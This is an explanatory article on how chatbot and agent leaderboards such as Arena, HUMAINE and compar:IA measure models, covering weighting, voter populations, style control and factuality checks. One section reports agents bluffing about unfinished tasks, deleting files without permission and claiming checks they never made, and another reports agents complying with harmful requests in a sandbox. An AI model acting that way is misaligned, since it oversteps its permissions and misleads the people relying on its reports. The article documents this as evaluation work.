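An estimate of the average for a random model weights each session by 1 divided by its chance of being assigned the model it used. Here the weights are 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 for the first model and 1 / 0.1 = 10 for the other two. The weighted average is (560 × 1.25 + 60 × 10 + 50 × 10) / 3,000 = 60 per cent, and the effects are +10, 0 and −10 again. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the ranking reflects current models and tasks.

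Weighting corrects the estimate but can't make up for the lack of data on models with few sessions. With 1,000 sessions for each model, the 95 per cent interval around the first model's effect would be about ±2.4 points. With 800, 100 and 100 sessions, it would be ±5.0, because the comparison depends on the two models with only 100 sessions each.

A model's effect also changes when the list of models changes. If a fourth model with a success rate of 80 per cent joins, a randomly chosen model succeeds 65 per cent of the time. The first model's effect then falls from +10 to +5, although its own success rate is the same. On 13 August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5 (high), had an effect of +12.19 per cent among 49 models, according to Arena (2026). We can't tell from that figure whether it was better than the leader of an earlier month.

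Arena calculated a separate ranking for each signal and averaged them, so the 12 per cent figure also doesn't mean that Opus 5 completed 12 per cent more tasks. With five signals, a model that gains 10 points on one and nothing on the others rises by 2 points overall, whether the gain comes from finishing tasks or from not calling tools that don't exist. A company that cares about one signal will learn more from that signal's ranking.

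The method could eventually evaluate an agent's *harness* as well as its model. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools. If Arena assigned models and harnesses independently at random, it could estimate the effect of each. At launch, it varied only the model that chooses which tools to call. When Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness for coding, the choice of harness could significantly change the cost even when success rates were similar.

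### The November 2026 revision

On 18 November 2026, Arena changed its signals and definitions and introduced the Agent Arena Index, which reports scores in points instead of percentages. Arena now has separate indexes for office work, coding and chat. Its *Coding Index* (2026) no longer includes tool hallucination and lists four signals: task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability.

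These were some of the leading models on 22 November, when the coding ranking covered about 1.06 million sessions and 69 models:

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 |
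| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but trails Sonnet 5.5 by 8 points on task completion, so its lead seems to come from the other signals. A company that mainly wants finished tasks could choose Sonnet 5.5, which costs about a quarter as much. A company whose staff spend all day correcting an agent might find Fable worth the extra money if its advantage is in steerability.

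The new points resemble the scores on Arena's text leaderboard, but they come from separate sessions, not from votes between two answers, so a gap of 107 points may not mean the same win rate in both places. The August percentages and the November points aren't comparable either, because both the scale and the signals have changed.

### Looking for misconduct in real sessions

A user can approve a task without knowing that the agent did something wrong, and the session then counts as a success. Arena's June analysis found agents that left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

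The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index uses three signals, which are unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never made.

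A set of 90,000 sessions has about 3,300 per model. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of them, the sampling error is only about ±0.5 percentage points, so the accuracy of the labels matters more. Suppose the labeller catches 90 per cent of the real failures but also flags 3 per cent of the harmless sessions. It will flag 4.7 per cent of all sessions, and 62 per cent of those flags will be false alarms. A second model that misbehaves half as often will have 3.9 per cent of its sessions flagged, so the published figures would make the two models look similar.

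A labeller used to find rare failures must raise very few false alarms. To measure its errors, people should check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions, because the flagged ones alone won't show which failures it missed. If the labeller is a language model, the check should also cover each provider separately. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70 per cent more often than humans do. That finding concerns preferences, but a judge might well also be lenient towards its own model when labelling failures such as a deleted file.

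Another limitation of real sessions is that few users ask for anything dangerous. Arena's first safety ranking for agents, published on 3 December 2026, got around this by using old transcripts as a test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each received every request five times in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no internet connection. Other models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

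On average the agents complied in about 15 per cent of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6 per cent and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2 per cent. The sandbox also recorded what the agents did before they answered. They complied in 26.9 per cent of runs that began with using a tool and 2.1 per cent of runs that began with writing a reply. Some agents refused only after they had started on the task, which a transcript of the final answers alone would not show.

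M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3 per cent of the requests at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 44.2 per cent chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95 per cent. So the model reliably refused some requests and was inconsistent about others, and testing each request only once would have missed many that it sometimes carries out.

The requests came from real users, so they are probably closer to what a public service receives than questions written by researchers. But the test replays only the request, so nobody in the sandbox can reword it after a refusal or explain an innocent reason for asking, as the user could have in the original conversation.

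## Who takes part, what they ask and how their standards change

Two contests could run the same chatbots under the same rules and still rank them differently, because their users differ. Someone who tries new AI models for fun asks different questions from a student doing homework, and may prefer a different answer to the same question. Users' standards also change, so an answer that satisfied people in 2023 may disappoint them a year later.

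### Volunteers and paid workers

In 2018 the ConvAI organisers had two groups evaluate the bots: volunteers, who chatted with them for fun, and paid workers from Toloka, an online marketplace for small jobs. Both groups had the same instructions and scored the bots in the same way, so comparing them shows what difference payment makes. The workers who decided the grand prize came from Mechanical Turk and had a different set-up.

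| | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,197 | 1,209 |
| Conversations longer than three turns | 53% | 44% |
| Average messages in those longer conversations | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| Average words in a user's message | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Average score for the bots | 2.70 | 2.76 |

Volunteers were more likely than paid workers to give up within three turns, and they wrote shorter messages. But the volunteers who stayed talked slightly longer than the workers did. Even among the paid conversations, almost half ended within three turns. The organisers warn that up to half of the data from such an experiment may be unusable.

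It is less clear whether paid workers or volunteers give higher scores. Dinan and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk workers tended to rate the bots higher than volunteers did, but the workers used a four-point scale and their conversations stopped automatically after four to six turns. The organisers also wrote that paid workers generally give higher scores, but the Toloka averages, which come from the fairest comparison, don't support that.

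Workers returned far more often than volunteers. About 100 workers held at least 10 conversations each, so they supplied at least 1,000 of the 3,197 conversations. Only about 10 volunteers held more than two. Repeat users let an organiser identify people who always rate harshly and correct for it, but their ratings provide fewer independent opinions than the same number of ratings from different people.

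People who held only one or two conversations gave the bots lower scores. The organisers suspect that newcomers expect too much, and propose letting people practise and then counting only the scores of those who return. In the first Alexa Prize, however, frequent users gave slightly lower ratings than users overall.

The organisers concluded that the task had been too dull to bring volunteers back. They did not conclude that contests should stop using volunteers, who behave more like a chatbot's real users. For a future contest, they proposed letting users choose the topic and giving them something specific to find out from the bot, followed by a short quiz. The quiz would also show who had taken the conversation seriously, which the organisers had no systematic way to tell in 2018.

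### Alexa owners and Arena visitors

The Alexa Prize reached people who owned a voice assistant and said "let's chat" to it. Most had not come to evaluate anything. Soper and colleagues conclude that socialbots were so new that users were still working out the norms for talking to them. Some low ratings may therefore come from people who wanted an ordinary voice assistant.

Arena's visitors come to a website for comparing models. LMArena describes them as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the proportions. Its *Privacy Policy* lists age and country of residence as examples of demographic data, so the company may know more about some visitors than this description suggests. LMArena has argued that a changing set of users and prompts reduces bias and reflects diverse real-world uses. Turnover does limit any one person's influence, but new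 visitors may well resemble the old ones because they too have chosen to spend time comparing chatbots.

Arena's battle log from 2023 and 2024 offers some indirect evidence of who takes part. Of the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, 57 per cent were on English prompts, 11 per cent on Chinese, 9 per cent on Russian and less than 2 per cent on Spanish. Russian prompts received about five times as many votes as Spanish ones, although more people speak Spanish. An overall ranking from these votes therefore reflected Russian speakers' preferences much more than Spanish speakers'.

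The most active 1 per cent of voter codes cast 22 per cent of the votes. Someone who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once, unless the organiser limits how many of each person's votes count or gives each person the same total weight. Equal weighting requires a reliable way to recognise people, which an open website may not have.

### Recruiting people with known backgrounds

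An organiser who wants to know whose opinions a ranking represents can recruit people and ask about their backgrounds. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants filled in a survey about themselves, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The group included samples from Britain and the United States matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Even so, the group as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

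The recruits came from Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. Prolific now has its own leaderboard, HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work at Prolific, describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, aiming for balanced numbers in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compared them.

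Unlike ConvAI, HUMAINE also had a way to deal with careless conversations. It used a language model to detect one-word messages, repeated pasting and signs of disengagement, and to warn participants during the chat. It removed participants after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6 per cent of them. Warnings probably work better with paid participants, who have a reason to heed them, than with anonymous volunteers.

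Balanced groups make it possible to study minorities, but they don't match the population. HUMAINE corrects for this by *reweighting*, which gives each group the influence it would have in a representative sample. A statistical model first estimates a general strength for each chatbot and an adjustment for each group. It then combines them:

population strength = general strength + (1/√3) × (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)

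Each adjustment is an average over the groups, weighted by their shares of the population. Suppose a chatbot's adjustment is +0.3 among people under 35, 0 among those aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 among those aged 55 and over. If the youngest group makes up 30 per cent of adults and the oldest 40 per cent, the age adjustment is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.03. Because the formula adds the three adjustments, it can't represent a preference found only among young Republicans.

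Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank among the 28 models, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Some of these differences are due to chance, especially lower down the list, where many models were too close to separate. But chance should affect the ethnic and political groups too, so the larger differences between age groups probably reflect real differences in taste.

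If most voters in a contest are young adults, the top-ranked chatbot could be one that older people would rank much lower. More votes from young adults wouldn't correct this.

HUMAINE covers only two countries and doesn't balance its groups by gender, education or income. Its participants are all people who take part in paid online studies, and age quotas don't change that. Scores for small groups are also less certain. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a subset of HUMAINE in which one ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another only 1,392. The second group's scores would have error bars about three times as wide.

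Like Arena, the French government's contest, compar:IA, is open to anyone. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with 89 per cent of the data in French. Users need no account, and the site doesn't ask about age, education or occupation. This makes it easy to take part, but the organisers can't reweight the votes by group or tell whether one group is behind a result.

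Outreach can quickly change who takes part. Schools and universities already use compar:IA widely, and its organisers expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. The site had received about 300,000 visitors up to February. If many of the students vote, a chatbot could move up the ranking because the voters are younger.

Anyone using the French data should also check how the models were paired. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,293 votes for one answer or the other on French prompts. Of these votes, 72 per cent compared models paired at random and 19 per cent compared models that users chose themselves. Researchers can leave out the pairs that users chose, as Arena does.

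### What people ask

People use different platforms for different kinds of requests. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 26 per cent of prompts from the middle of 2025 involved code, 37 per cent counted as hard and 12 per cent asked for creative writing (a prompt can belong to several categories). HUMAINE participants asked for technical assistance in only 2.4 per cent of conversations and sought information in 71.5 per cent. The platforms used different labels, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

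On compar:IA, science and technology made up 18 per cent of the topics and education 14 per cent. Termignon and colleagues think professional uses are underrepresented because users know that the site may publish their prompts. They also suspect that the site's French branding encourages users to ask more about French language and culture than French speakers would normally ask a chatbot.

None of these mixtures is a good guide to how most people use chatbots. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study of 1.58 million messages from adults with consumer accounts, which found a shift from work towards personal matters. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) notes that non-work messages rose from 53 to over 70 per cent of ChatGPT use, and that most conversations sought writing help, practical guidance or information.

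Arena conversations are also short. In the 2025 data, only 18 per cent of prompts came from conversations with more than one turn. Termignon and colleagues suggest that people on such sites write short, simple prompts to test a model rather than to get something done. In such short conversations, a model's ability to keep track of a long project has little effect on its score.

In the earlier Arena log, about 9 per cent of the votes on unchanged models were on prompts marked as frequently repeated. Voters called both answers bad in 11 per cent of these battles, compared with 17 per cent overall, so the repeated prompts were probably easier. Each repetition gives the same small task more influence on the ranking. Organisers can reduce this influence by counting only a sample of the votes on each repeated prompt.

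The number of votes in a session can affect the ranking. In 2025 about 70 per cent of Arena votes were the first in their session. If the visitor continued, two new models received the earlier conversation, including the winning answer. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. A shift towards longer sessions would therefore have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hurt the Gemini models, even if the models themselves had not changed. LMArena found that the Gemini models' decline was smaller when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model.

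### How the mix of prompts can change the winner

Suppose chatbot A wins 60 per cent of its coding battles against chatbot B, but only 45 per cent of their other battles. If 20 per cent of prompts are about coding, A's overall win rate is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%

and B ranks first. If coding grows to 50 per cent of prompts, A's win rate becomes

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%

and A ranks first. They change places when coding passes one-third of the prompts. On Arena's scale, A goes from 14 points behind to 17 points ahead, a swing of 31 points. That is more than the gap between the first and eighth models on the November 2026 text leaderboard. The confidence intervals give no warning, because they describe chance variation within the current mix of prompts.

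Caoui's analysis of Arena votes suggests that real preferences can differ in this way. Voters on mathematics and coding prompts tended to favour models with high scores on coding tests. On writing, casual conversation and information-seeking prompts, they tended to favour models with lower coding scores, after accounting for the models' other qualities. Voters liked complex language in answers to technical questions but mostly disliked it in practical advice. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results are associations, so they don't prove that training a model to code makes it worse at conversation.

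A separate leaderboard for each category avoids the need to choose a single mix of prompts. A would lead the coding table and B the other, and a software company could use the coding table. But each table has fewer votes, so its intervals are wider, and its results depend on how a program sorts the prompts.

LMArena's own data show how much the sorting can matter. In 2025 it replaced the language model that decided which prompts belonged in its instruction-following category. On a test set, 57 per cent of the prompts that the old model put in the category belonged there, and it found 89 per cent of those that should have been included. For the new model the figures were 89 and 70 per cent. The share of prompts in the category equals

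true share × proportion found / proportion of selected prompts that are correct

The share measured by the old labelling model is 0.886 / 0.566, or about 1.57, times the true share. For the new model, the ratio is 0.698 / 0.886, or about 0.79. Changing models would therefore halve the category's measured share even if visitors asked the same things as before. LMArena attributes most of the drop in its own figures to this change. An organiser should relabel old prompts with the new model before comparing categories over time.

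Reweighting keeps a single ranking but calculates it for a chosen mix of prompts. Each vote gets a weight:

weight = category's share in the target mix / category's share in the contest

Suppose the contest has 500 coding battles and 500 others, but an organisation's staff use chatbots for coding only 20 per cent of the time. Coding votes get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the others get 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If A won 300 coding battles and 225 others, its weighted win rate is (300 × 0.4 + 225 × 1.6) / 1,000 = 48 per cent. B is the better choice for this organisation, although A won more battles. Because the weights are unequal, the estimate from these 1,000 votes is only about as precise as one from 735 equally weighted votes.

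Caoui used a similar idea to estimate what different models are worth to consumers, averaging over a mix of prompts based on ChatGPT use instead of Arena's own. This assumes that Arena visitors who ask for practical advice judge the answers as ChatGPT users would. If the two groups differ in age or patience, reweighting by topic won't correct for differences in how they judge. It also can't supply votes on subjects that nobody in the contest asked about.

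### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The provider may have changed it, or users may have come to expect more. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying *frozen models*, which stay the same after release. Some were dated releases that a provider had promised not to change, and others were open-weight models. They used 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

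Arena's "both are bad" button is useful here because it records an absolute verdict. Suppose a voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a minimum standard r. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Even when the models are frozen, such votes can become more common because voters raise their standards or notice more faults. They can also become more common because the answers get worse, for example if the prompts get harder or the website changes how it runs the models.

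The researchers estimated the trend with a regression:

chance of "both are bad" = usual level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own level, so β measures how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. These were the monthly changes in percentage points:

| | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
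| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" made up 17.1 per cent of votes on average, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Fourteen pairs of chatbots had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The ranking was more stable than the share of "both are bad" votes, which rose by about 14 points between January and August 2024. When voters chose one answer, they chose the stronger model's about as often in August as in January, though a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction is within the margin of error. The evidence for stability in 2023 is weaker. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models.

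The researchers then looked for causes other than the voters:

- **Harder prompts.** After they adjusted for language, difficulty, conversation length and whether the prompt involved code or mathematics, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts in single-turn conversations it was 1.30.
- **Changes to the models' set-up.** A new hidden instruction or length limit would probably change how much a model writes. Among models whose answers kept a stable length, the rise was 1.16 points.
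- **Changes to the website.** Within the periods between changes to the voting page, the rise was between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on how many changes the researchers counted.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. Among voter codes that appeared over at least a month, the share of these votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same code, and by 2.30 points a month when the same code voted on the same pair. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each later month of arrival, a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

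Rising expectations are a plausible cause of the change in voters' standards. Models on Arena improved enough that the average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against the average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all battles in which voters rejected both answers was 19.4 per cent at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. Seeing one strong model did not make a person harsher in the next battle, so if better models raised voters' standards, they did so gradually.

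The data can't confirm that cause because Arena's models improved almost steadily over time, and any other influence that grew over the same months would have produced the same pattern. It's also impossible to tell from the log whether voters raised their standards or read more carefully.

The voter codes also match people only roughly, because they come from network addresses. Without the text of the prompts, the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical ones. Their closest substitute was the set of frequently repeated prompts, where the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month but too uncertain to exclude zero.

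The timing of the votes also limits how far the result applies. Of these votes, 92 per cent date from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair of models that Arena tested for only about two months. The long-term trend therefore depends on joining many short, overlapping comparisons. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards kept rising as fast as models improved in 2025 and 2026.

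### Anchoring verdicts to frozen models

A provider that tracked only its own "both are bad" rate could easily mistake harsher voters for a worse product. Of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and the rate rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the 18. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted them. This removed most of the drift, cutting the average rise to 0.19 points, but three models still had a clear rise and one had a clear fall.

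Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 per cent of a chatbot's battles in January and 21 per cent in June. If the rate for pairs of frozen models rises from 16 to 22 per cent over the same months, the increase is not evidence that the chatbot has got worse. If that rate stays at 16 per cent, the provider should look for a fault.

An organiser should therefore date every absolute verdict and keep some frozen models in the contest for comparison, although some visitors will then get answers from old models. Because the frozen models will face new prompts each month, showing voters the same saved prompts and answers at regular intervals would be a stricter check. The unadjusted figures are also worth publishing, since a rise in rejected answers may mean that people now need more from a chatbot.

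The same caution applies to star ratings. If Alexa users' standards rose in a similar way, a socialbot that received the same average rating two years in a row had improved.

Arena's scores depend on relative verdicts, which only partly protects them from changes in voters' standards. If Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie, harsher voters pull the scores closer together. Suppose a stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes against a rival. If 70 per cent of votes are decisive, its lead is 83 points. If only 60 per cent are, the lead shrinks to 70 points, although neither model has changed. The order stays the same, but a smaller lead than last year's doesn't necessarily mean the rival has caught up.

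## When voters prefer an answer that is not more accurate

Voters who have become harder to please don't necessarily check more facts. An Arena visitor can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, tidier or friendlier, but has to look up whether a date or a dosage is right. People who asked because they didn't know the answer will also have trouble spotting a mistake. Voters therefore judge partly by signs that often go with a good answer, such as detail, clear formatting, a confident tone, a list of sources or agreement with what they already believed.

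Presentation can make an answer better. Numbered steps help someone who is resetting a router, so voters have good reason to prefer them. But presentation can also hide an error. Voters may choose a neat table of medicine doses with one wrong figure over a plain paragraph with the right ones, because nothing on the screen shows that the figure is wrong, and the log records that vote the same way as a vote for the router steps.

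In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers fact-checked 50 conversations by hand. Most contained no facts to check, because people had asked for recommendations or talked about feelings, politics or morals. The researchers found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

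### What goes with winning

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival to Arena in which users of a chat application occasionally compare two anonymous answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other won 67 per cent of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users associate the wait with more careful thinking, though slow models may also be better in ways the analysis didn't measure.

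Tone also affects how people vote. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used a language model to sort Arena answers by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and beat mildly negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54 per cent of battles, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Emoji made almost no difference once the analysis took tone, length and formatting into account.

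Citations provide the best evidence that voters can reward a sign of quality when the quality itself is missing. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Citations that supported the claim were associated with winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

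Three experts who judged 100 of the battles agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, leaving out ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so these voters weren't choosing at random. But voters who see a row of links apparently give credit for them without opening many.

The evidence here concerns length, layout, tone and sources, and none of these studies measured the effect of confidence on its own. It is plausible that voters prefer a guess stated as fact to one qualified with "probably".

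### How style control works

*Style control* is a statistical adjustment that removes from a score the part explained by length and formatting. LMSYS introduced it on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

ln(odds that A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + γ_1 × length + γ_2 × headings + γ_3 × bold + γ_4 × lists

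As before, θ is a model's strength. The four features describe how A's answer differs from B's, and each γ is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the votes. Headings, bold text and lists are counts of elements in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting. LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then standardises these differences, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation.

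The regression can separate the effect of answer length from model strength because a model's answers aren't always longer than its opponents'. If models do better in the battles where their answer is longer, the regression attributes that pattern to length.

Suppose A and B meet in 1,000 battles. To keep the arithmetic simple, length counts as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is longer.

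| | Battles | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| All battles | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

Without the length term, A's lead is 400 × log10(550 / 450), or 35 points. With it, the regression has to satisfy two equations:

θ_A − θ_B + γ = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

θ_A − θ_B − γ = ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.619

Adding them and halving the result gives θ_A − θ_B = −0.107, so B now leads by 19 points. The length coefficient γ is 0.512, so having the longer answer adds 89 points. A won more battles because it wrote the longer answer four times out of five. On the adjusted scores, A would win only 47 per cent of battles between answers of equal length.

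In LMSYS's real data, the coefficient for length was 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer has odds of winning of e^0.249 = 1.28, so it should win 56 per cent of the time, which equals a lead of 43 points on Arena's scale. The coefficients for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold, or between 3 and 5 points each.

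These coefficients depend on which other variables are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term the coefficient for lists includes part of the effect of length. The small coefficient of 0.031 doesn't mean that voters don't care about lists.

The adjustment moved several well-known models when LMSYS introduced it:

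| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most when the ranking was adjusted for style. Visitors had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and style was part of the reason.

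Arena's text leaderboard now appears to use style control by default. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, labels the ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". The text scores from November 2026 discussed earlier have probably been adjusted already, so a reader shouldn't mark down a wordy model a second time. The search leaderboard became an exception in August 2025, when Arena found that style had different effects there and went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied them.

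### When length is part of the quality

A longer answer may win because it is better. Suppose that in the constructed example, the longer answer usually contains a necessary step that the shorter one omits. The 1,000 votes and the adjusted scores would be the same, but the adjustment would now remove credit that A had earned by giving complete answers more often. The regression can't distinguish this case from one in which the extra length is padding.

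LMSYS acknowledged the problem when it introduced the method. Its example was a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be right.

Some evidence suggests that voters favor longer answers more when the extra length is useful. Miroyan and colleagues found that the length coefficient was 0.156 for simple factual questions, less than half the 0.334 for all questions. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that in compar:IA, the French government's contest, a length advantage of one standard deviation went with 45 per cent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6 per cent higher among longer ones. This is consistent with people wanting enough detail and not caring about more. A regression with a single length coefficient assumes that length has the same effect for every request, so it may penalize a full explanation too much and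 a padded factual answer too little.

The French study also adjusted for readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary, in addition to length and formatting. With this broader adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The researchers tested whether the adjusted ranking was a better guide to ability by comparing it with test scores that don't depend on votes. The broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models and had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the unadjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered this to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone also lowered the correlation with each of the other six tests, though all these differences could be due to chance. So there is no evidence that style control brings the French ranking closer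 to measured ability, and some hint that it removes useful information.

The researchers recommend publishing the rankings with and without style control side by side. This is good advice because the setting can change which model comes first. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control, the default there, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. A model that ranks high either way is a safer choice than one whose position depends on the setting.

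An experiment would measure the effect of formatting on votes better than another regression. An organiser could make a second version of an answer with the same claims but different formatting, then show voters both versions in random order. Any consistent preference would then come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way, since shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

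### Arena's factuality ranking

Style control also can't identify a short, plain answer that is wrong. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that checks the claims themselves. The method has five steps:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "the current president is doing a good job" doesn't.
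3. Several AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The gap between the two averages becomes a fractional vote for the more accurate answer, and a wider gap gives a stronger vote.
5. It fits one set of scores to the visitors' votes and the factuality votes together.

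The last step minimises a weighted sum of two errors, apart from a small technical term:

total error = (1 − w) × error in predicting visitors' votes + w × error in predicting factuality votes

The default weight w is 25 per cent. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of visitors' votes but gets only 45 per cent of the factuality votes. With only these two models, the combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 45% = 56 per cent, and A's lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 44. A would fall behind only if it got less than 20 per cent of the factuality votes. If A had won only 52 per cent of visitors' votes, it would fall behind with less than 44 per cent of the factuality votes. The default weight can therefore easily reorder the closely matched models at the top, but a model that visitors strongly prefer can stay ahead despite quite a poor factuality record.

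In comparisons of factuality, an answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one. A model could therefore score well by refusing to answer, but visitors would vote against it.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, the average answer contained five claims, and 87 per cent of all claims were true. If errors were independent, about 50 per cent of answers with five claims would be entirely correct (0.87^5). Search answers contained almost ten claims on average, of which 89 per cent were true, so by the same assumption about 31 per cent of answers with ten claims would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would leave more answers without any. Even so, voters must often be choosing between two answers that both contain mistakes.

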